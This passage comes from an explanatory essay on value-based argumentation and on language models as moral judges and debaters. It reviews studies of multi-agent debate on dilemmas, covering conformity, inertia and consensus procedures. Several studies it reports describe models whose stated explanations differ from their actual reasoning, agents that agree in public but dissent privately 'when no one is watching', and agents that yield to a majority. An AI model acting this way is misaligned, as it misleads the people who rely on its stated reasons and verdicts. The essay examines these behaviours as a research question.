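Precision is the share of the program's labels that match the human ones, recall is the share of the human labels that it finds, and F1 combines the two. The new program misses few values, but about a quarter of the labels it assigns don't match the human annotators' choices. That may be accurate enough to compare large collections of text, as Li and colleagues wanted to do, but in a VAF a single wrong label can change whether an attack succeeds. Schwartz's list also has no separate entry for privacy. A program might file P under self-direction, which covers autonomy, or under security if the girl fears what her father will do. In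 the second case, S and P would promote the same value, and no ranking of values could decide between them.

Better software can solve only part of this problem, because the students in Argentina disagreed about which values the insulin arguments promoted. When people disagree like this, a program that matches the majority's labels misrepresents the minority's view. A company could ask the people who make the arguments which values they have in mind, and use the software only to suggest answers.

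The program would also need a ranking of values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that a ranking obtained from a language model can depend on the length of the model's answers. They tested five small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas involving 301 values. In the short format, the model chose one of two actions. They then estimated the strength of each value from the wins and losses, using an algorithm designed to rate players in team games and treating each action's values as a team.

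In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for its preferred values first. Nair and Wang scored each value by where it first appeared. If privacy first came up in the second of ten arguments, its position was 0.2. A lower average position across answers meant a stronger preference. The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. So did rankings from long answers with different numbers of arguments, although those from 10 and 20 arguments were more alike. Models trained to follow human preferences were somewhat more consistent than the versions without that training.

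Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurements. Choosing an action and deciding what to mention first are different tasks, and GPT-4o identified the values in the long answers, no doubt with some errors. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones. Still, a designer who takes a ranking from a language model should check that it stays the same when the model gives longer answers.

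### Language models as judges and debaters

A language model could also judge the arguments directly, without a graph. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, would reach the same results as QuAD, a formal method of gradual argumentation. The models read 19 online debates and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. They saw the arguments in order, without the arrows of a graph, and ranked them by strength. For QuAD, every argument had a base score of 0.5.

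Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain instruction, the average correlation was 0.11 for both the online debates and the play. When the prompt included three worked examples and the models reasoned step by step, it rose to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. With the same prompting, it was higher for the play's shortest act, which has 11 arguments (0.43), than for its longest, which has 39 (0.33).

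These figures show that the models did not follow QuAD closely, but that does not mean they judged badly. QuAD gave every argument the same starting score, so a model could score worse for sensibly ranking an implausible argument low. A different formula might also have ranked the arguments differently, just as the choice of formula sometimes changed the feeding robot's pace. If a designer wants a model to follow a particular formal rule, a safer approach is to have an ordinary program calculate the result. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) does this with the grounded extension. The difficult part is then building an accurate graph. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into a benchmark that separately tests the skills this requires, including finding arguments in a text and assessing their quality.

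Debates written by AI systems may be harder to turn into a VAF than debates between people. Li and colleagues took 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and had five systems, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write debates to match the human ones. The human debates drew on 4.9 of Schwartz's ten values on average, and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. The larger difference was within single speeches. Li and colleagues measured how widely a speech spreads over the values by its entropy,

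H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the share of the speech that appeals to value v. It is 0 if the whole speech appeals to one value, and rises as the appeals spread out. The average was 1.25 for people and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. With natural logarithms, that is like dividing a speech equally among 3.5 values in one case and 4.3 to 4.7 in the other.

These measurements came from the same software that labels too many values, but human judges noticed a similar difference. In a blind test with 120 university debaters, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than people for making its values clear (6.0 against 5.8 out of 7). But when judges compared a human debate with an AI one, they chose the human debate as more focused on a core of values 74 per cent of the time. Competitive debaters presumably train for such focus, so the gap might be smaller with ordinary speakers. When a group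 has to decide about alerts, a speech that appeals to safety, trust, autonomy and tradition at once makes it hard to tell which value must outrank privacy for the argument to succeed.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well language models can defend their moral decisions, regardless of what they decide. Nine models responded to 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer. For each response, another model identified the pattern of argument and asked the critical questions that Walton's theory attaches to that pattern. Two judge models then scored the defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. A defence failed if it received the lowest score on any of these three criteria. The judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people settled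 the rest.

Overall, 18.2 per cent of the defences failed. The rate was 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, about 51 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures were relevant reasons that did not quite support the conclusion, rather than contradictions, often because the models had started to hedge. Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring doesn't separate evasions from justified qualifications. In a real dilemma, admitting that a good objection weakens one's case may be the honest response, so a high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is bad.

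A model's explanation can use a different kind of argument from its reasoning, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants to record a machine's arguments. Henselmans and colleagues analysed both texts for eight of the models. In 72 per cent of the reasoning texts, the main pattern was value-based practical reasoning, in which an agent argues for an action because it promotes a value. The explanation used a different pattern from the reasoning in 20 to 42 per cent of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences were twice as common in the explanations (16 per cent) as in the reasoning (8 per cent). For example, a model might decide to keep the girl's secret because she spoke in confidence, but explain that alerts do more harm than good, and her parents could then refute the explanation without addressing the reason for the decision.

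### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies shows whether people would accept a formal model's verdict after thinking about it. The experiments on people either measured first reactions or gave participants instructions that taught part of the rule. The tests of language models used other models or disputed formulas as the standard. A better experiment would start by letting each participant build the graph. Participants would say which arguments conflict, in which direction, and which values each argument promotes, and they could add arguments. They would then rank the values by comparing them in pairs, and could leave a pair unranked. They would repeat the ranking two weeks later, because no model can be expected to predict a participant's answers better than the participant repeats them.

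The researchers would then change one argument and keep the values the same. Half of the participants who put privacy first and accept P would learn that the girl has since agreed to let the company tell her aunt. This fact defeats P, so a VAF predicts that they will give P up. If people only choose arguments for their favourite value, they will keep P. The researchers should ask separately which arguments a participant accepts and what she would do, because ambiguity between the two makes the Argentine results hard to interpret. They would also need many more participants than the illegal-evidence experiment, in which only nine of the 56 students were in the group that best tested the model's prediction about accepting both arguments. At that rate, getting 200 people into that group would take about 1,250 participants.

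Finally, each participant would see the model's verdict on her own graph and the steps behind it, and could change her answer, her graph or her ranking, or reject the rule. Another group would see a verdict from a different rule with an equally detailed explanation, since people may accept any verdict that a machine presents confidently. If most people kept their graph and ranking but changed their answer, and did so more often for the VAF's verdict than for the other, that would be good evidence for using VAFs even where they predict first reactions badly. If most people kept their answer and rejected the rule, designers should look for a different one. Language models could do the same tasks, with short and long answers and with and without the graph, to show whether their answers are closer to the formal rules' verdicts or to the answers of the people they are supposed to advise.

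## Whether exchanging arguments brings agreement or only conformity

Suppose a parent and a privacy advocate discuss alerts and both end up supporting a counsellor's phone call. Each may have heard a reason that made the call acceptable, or the advocate may have given in because she spoke last and everyone else had already agreed. The vote is the same in both cases, but in the second the company has learned little about whether its policy respects her values, and she may drop her support once she leaves the room.

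### Simulated agents

Software agents that follow Black and Atkinson's rules for deliberation can't give in like this, because each agrees to an action only if its own ranking of values makes the action acceptable. Simulating them therefore shows what exchanging arguments can achieve without social pressure. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black and Bentley, 2011) reports simulations of 1.8 million random cases. In each case, a program gave two agents random rankings of two to ten values, then generated random arguments for and against two to ten actions and gave each agent half of them.

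Black and Bentley compared the dialogue with a simpler method, in which the agents exchange no arguments and only look for an action that both already accept. The simpler method failed more than half the time. The dialogue succeeded in up to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the number of actions, values and arguments, and it never failed where the simpler method had succeeded.

They also scored the quality of each outcome by checking whether the agents would still accept the action if they knew all of each other's arguments.

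| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Both agents would still accept the action | 3 |
| Only one would | 2 |
| Neither would | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 |

The simpler method scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3 per cent of runs. When the simpler method found several actions, Black and Bentley counted the one with the lowest score, which somewhat favours the dialogue. With only two actions to choose from, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won. Telling the girl's parents or telling nobody is a choice between two actions, which is another reason to look for a third. Arguing also takes time, and the average length of a dialogue grew exponentially with the number of arguments, although the growth slowed when there were many values and actions.

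The scoring ranks any agreement above none. Two agents earn one point if they agree on something that neither would accept if they knew all the facts, and nothing if they fail to agree. That may be right for choosing a restaurant, but a company that fails to agree on a new alert policy can keep the old one while it finds out more. If bad agreements lost points, the dialogue's lead would shrink. When the agents together held more than about 80 per cent of all possible arguments, any agreement they reached, by either method, was likely to be one that neither would accept on full information. Black and Bentley doubt that real debates contain so many arguments, or that objections are as common in them as in the simulation.

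In their simulation, the two agents never started with an argument in common. In *Arguing from similar positions*, Murphy, Black and Luck (2016) varied this overlap in about 5.5 million further dialogues and found that agents who started with similar arguments agreed less often. With ten values and ten actions, the correlation between similarity and success in reaching agreement was –0.96.

An argument can change an agent's mind only if it is new to that agent. If both agents know the same arguments, nothing they say changes what either accepts, so they agree only if they accepted a common action from the start. If they know different arguments, each move may change which actions the other accepts, and the dialogue ends as soon as they both accept the same one. The effect of overlap was small with two values, at most about 15 percentage points between no overlap and complete overlap, but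 it reached nearly 50 points with ten values.

This doesn't mean that the agents with different arguments reached better agreements. Murphy and colleagues counted agreements but did not score them. If both agents know every argument, any action they agree on would earn 3 points, because there is nothing left to learn. Agents with different arguments may stop when both happen to accept an action, although the next argument would have changed one agent's mind. The simulation varied only what the agents knew, so it did not test whether agents with similar rankings of values agree more often. Even so, it suggests that a company should invite people who know different things, since ten clinicians who have read the same reports have little to tell each other.

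### Language models debate everyday dilemmas

A language model has no fixed ranking of values to stop it from giving in. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They instructed the models to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus.

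Each debate ran for up to four rounds under one of two protocols. In *synchronous* debates, the models gave their verdicts and explanations at the same time and saw each other's only in the next round. In *round-robin* debates, they took turns, so the second model had read the first model's answer before giving its own.

In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict. It did so in 3.1 per cent of the dilemmas it debated with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those it debated with Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28 to 41 per cent, depending on the opponent. Some of these revisions may have had nothing to do with the opponent. When the researchers asked each model about the same dilemmas on its own, GPT-4.1 repeated its opening verdict from the debates about 86 per cent of the time, Claude about 75 per cent and Gemini only 54 per cent. The instructions were somewhat different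 than in the debates, but Gemini might well revise its verdict simply because it is asked again.

When Claude and GPT-4.1 took turns, the order affected how often they agreed in the first round. Nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in agreement in that round when Claude went first and about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did, compared with 66 per cent when neither could see the other's answer. So although GPT-4.1 was the model least likely to change a verdict it had given, it readily adopted Claude's when it had not yet given one. When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the order could affect the verdict. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of the debates cleared the writer and blamed the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

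### Measuring inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies, *inertia*, or sticking to one's own last verdict, and *conformity*, or moving towards verdicts that others have given. They gave each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = a(v) + b(v) + α × own(v) + γ₁ × earlier(v) + γ₂ × now(v).

Here a(v) is the model's general tendency to give the verdict, and b(v) is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The term own(v) is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the last round and 0 otherwise. The last two terms count how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds and how many agents have already given it in the current round. A verdict's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so α measures inertia, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. The table converts these coefficients into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

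| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model is choosing between two verdicts and would otherwise pick each half of the time. If another agent has just blamed the writer, GPT-4.1 will also blame the writer about 90 per cent of the time, Gemini 84 per cent and Claude 51 per cent. But in a separate test of DeepSeek-V3.2, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round roughly halved the odds that the model would choose it.

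"Conformity" may be an unfair name for this, because the second speaker also receives an explanation and may be persuaded by it. But in the synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 received similar explanations one round later and rarely changed its verdict. This doesn't prove that it ignored the reasons, since people also become harder to persuade once they have taken a public position. It does show that its verdict depended heavily on the timing of the explanations, which has no bearing on their quality.

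### Did the models come to share values?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked whether the explanations of models that agreed on a verdict were based on the same values. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. The similarity of two explanations was the number of values they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The table covers synchronous debates that began in disagreement.

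| Models | Consensus: first round | Consensus: last round | No consensus: first round | No consensus: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Similarity rose by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that ended in consensus, and much less in the others. The rise is larger than it may look, because it brought models that agreed almost to 0.53, the similarity between the labels that a human annotator and the labelling model gave to the same explanation.

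One model may have changed its verdict because the other persuaded it that autonomy mattered more. Or it may have adopted the other's verdict first and then found reasons in the text it had just read. The required format favours the second explanation, since each answer had to give the verdict before the reasons, and these models did no separate reasoning beforehand. In Black and Atkinson's dialogues, agents could agree while keeping different values. Here the values changed along with the verdict, which would be welcome if the models had examined them but worrying if they had only copied them.

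Changing the instructions while keeping the dilemmas the same also changed how often the models agreed. When the researchers told the models to give consensus as much weight as correctness, the share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that ended without consensus fell from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent. When they told the models to try to convince their opponent, the share rose to 23.9 per cent.

All these models date from 2025, and the three main ones are well behind current systems. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions from international surveys. For each turn, a model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Models strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. But a model's final answer to the survey question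 matched its first in more than 92 per cent of comparisons. Many of the models probably agreed from the start, since even under neutral instructions they strongly endorsed most of what they read. Still, the amount of agreement or objection in a transcript was a poor guide to whether any model had changed its position.

### From 6 to 95 per cent

Cooper and Velásquez (2026) report a much larger rise in agreement in *Narration-of-Thought*. Three agents debated in the roles of the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. The five scenarios included a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars. Before taking a position, each agent had to name the people affected, trace the consequences and admit uncertainties. Cooper and Velásquez tried four procedures, and the later ones included a moderator, which was also a language model.

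| Procedure | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| The agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions. | 6% |
| They may also propose new actions, and the moderator looks for a synthesis. | 9% |
| The moderator shows them its synthesis, and they accept it, accept it with changes or reject it. | 0% |
| The moderator writes a new proposal that addresses their changes, and they accept or reject it. | 95.1% |

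The last figure means that all three agents accepted the proposal in 78 of 82 debates. The researchers had planned 100, but in the other 18 the moderator found no synthesis to develop, so nobody voted. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78 per cent, still far above 6 per cent.

It is unclear how much of the rise in consensus reflects compromise, because the fourth stage changed two things at once. At the third stage, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change, so no debate reached full consensus. The fourth stage gave the agents a better proposal and also removed the option of accepting with changes. Agents that had been willing to accept the first synthesis with changes might also have accepted it unchanged if the only alternative was to reject it. Separating the two causes would require results for both proposals, each with and without the option of accepting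 with changes.

| | Three options on the ballot | Two options on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| First synthesis | 0% | not tested |
| Revised proposal | not tested | 95.1% |

The published figures don't show whether the ballot or the revision explains most of the rise. The ballot would explain nearly all of it if 90 per cent of debates reached consensus on the first synthesis with two options, but the revision would explain most of it if only 20 per cent did.

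The meaning of "consensus" also changed between the first procedure and the last. The first required three agents to arrive at the same action by themselves, while the last required them only to approve an action that someone else had written. Suppose the agent for the girl's parents wants any alert to arrive within an hour, and the agent for the girl wants to choose which adult receives it. Neither would propose the other's condition, but both might accept a text that included the two, which would be a real compromise. But the agents may also approve because rejection leaves them with nothing, or because language models tend to be agreeable.

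Some of the evidence points to compromise. The final proposal addressed an average of 2.98 of the three agents' requests. Only 4 of the 246 votes were rejections, and they came from agents whose interests the proposal damaged, such as the one representing future pedestrians in the self-driving scenario. These rejections suggest that the agents were not approving proposals automatically, but four votes are too few to show a pattern.

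The result also held with a moderator from another company. GPT-5.4-nano agents reached consensus in 44 of 50 debates, compared with 36 of 40 before. On 30 everyday dilemmas, 22 of 60 debates ended in agreement before the final vote and another 35 at the vote. However, in a later test on new dilemmas with a different moderator, only 52 per cent of debates reached consensus. Agents simply told to think step by step reached it in 63 per cent, so the special way of reasoning probably did not produce the agreement.

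The agents were not real stakeholders, and Cooper and Velásquez warn that convergence between them is not consent. A company that ran this procedure on its alert policy would learn only that a language model playing a teenager had accepted a proposal. People who used the Habermas Machine to draft common statements, by contrast, could reject a draft on their own behalf.

### Tests that separate reasons from conformity

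On factual questions, researchers can check whether agreement made a group more accurate. They can't do this for a conflict between safety and privacy, so they have to look at how the group reached agreement. Four changes to a debate would help.

| Test | Result that would point to conformity |
|---|---|
| Vary the speaking order. | The decision follows whoever spoke first. |
| Ask for private votes as well as public ones. | Agents agree in public and disagree in private. |
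| Plant bad arguments. | Bad arguments change as many votes as good ones. |
| Ask again afterwards. | Agents return to their first answers once they are alone. |

All four need a control group that reconsiders the question without hearing from anyone, because some answers change anyway. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, included one when they compared debate with solitary reconsideration on 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgment. The agents were copies of three small open models. When an agent was about to change its answer, the researchers made it answer at once, before it had written any reasons of its own. Among agents that had read others' messages, 49 to 65 per cent already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 13 to 35 per cent in the control group. So in many cases, an agent wrote its reasons for changing its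 mind after it had already decided.

The agents were still influenced by arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed them either another agent's answer or only its reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the combined influence on questions about values. The agents seem to have responded to what they read and written a justification afterwards.

The group still lost much of its independence. On questions with a known answer, one can measure how closely the agents' successes and failures coincide with a correlation ρ, and convert this into an effective number of independent voters among three agents:

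n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

n is 3 when the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had first disagreed on, n was between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control group. Three agreeing debaters therefore provided hardly more evidence than one. Debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, but unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common than in the control group.

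Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested whether speaking order affects models' debates on moral dilemmas. They tried every possible order and found an effect in two of their three main models. The test needs few resources, and anyone who uses round-robin debate for a decision about values can repeat it.

Several research groups tried private votes in 2026. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), nine models first decided privately, then read ambiguous comments from others and decided publicly. Groups of models could converge in public on a decision that their members had not supported in private. The example closest to a value conflict is in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), where agents in a coalition discussed whether to endorse a bill with weak enforcement. In public, an agent treated the weak enforcement as a reason for a tactical endorsement. Off the record, it treated the same weakness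 as a reason to oppose the bill, and more readily admitted that open opposition could strain relations within the coalition.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which agents privately accepted a falsehood from the discussion but rarely endorsed it in public. A private vote can therefore reveal hidden persuasion as well as hidden dissent. However, a model's "private" answer is still a response to an instruction, and it may be no more sincere than the public one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) avoids this problem by examining models' internal activity. In three of the four models tested, agents that had given in to a majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. In two of these models, strengthening that representation restored the original answer.

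Researchers have mainly used factual questions to test whether planted bad arguments persuade models. Qian cites earlier work in which models gave up correct answers after a partner objected with invalid arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the effects of being asked again, seeing others' positions and seeing their reasoning as well. In a value conflict, a planted argument should give a bad reason for the same conclusion. For example, an agent could say that the company should email the girl's parents because email is older than text messaging. If this persuaded as many agents as the argument that an email might save her life, the quality of the reasons would not explain why agents changed their positions. None of the moral debates described here included such a comparison.

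Researchers can test whether people were persuaded or only conformed by asking them again a few weeks later. A language model normally retains nothing of the debate once the transcript is gone, so it may return to its first answer however good the arguments were. A fairer test would show it the arguments without the names or votes, then ask about a similar case. Batra and colleagues found that agreement lasted through twelve rounds, with 94 to 99 per cent of initially divided groups unanimous at the end. Because the agents could still see each other's answers, this shows that a group can sustain agreement, but not that its members would keep their answers alone.

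Cooper and Velásquez's procedure would be a good place to try the missing tests because it produced so much agreement. The moderator could sometimes present a sham proposal that claims to address everyone's requests but only rewords the first synthesis. The agent for the girl, who had asked to choose which adult to contact, would find that the email still went to her parents. If the agent accepted the sham as often as a real revision, the 95 per cent agreement would reflect the ballot more than the compromise. If the agent rejected the sham and accepted the real revision, that would be good evidence that the agents had read the proposals and judged them by the interests they represented.
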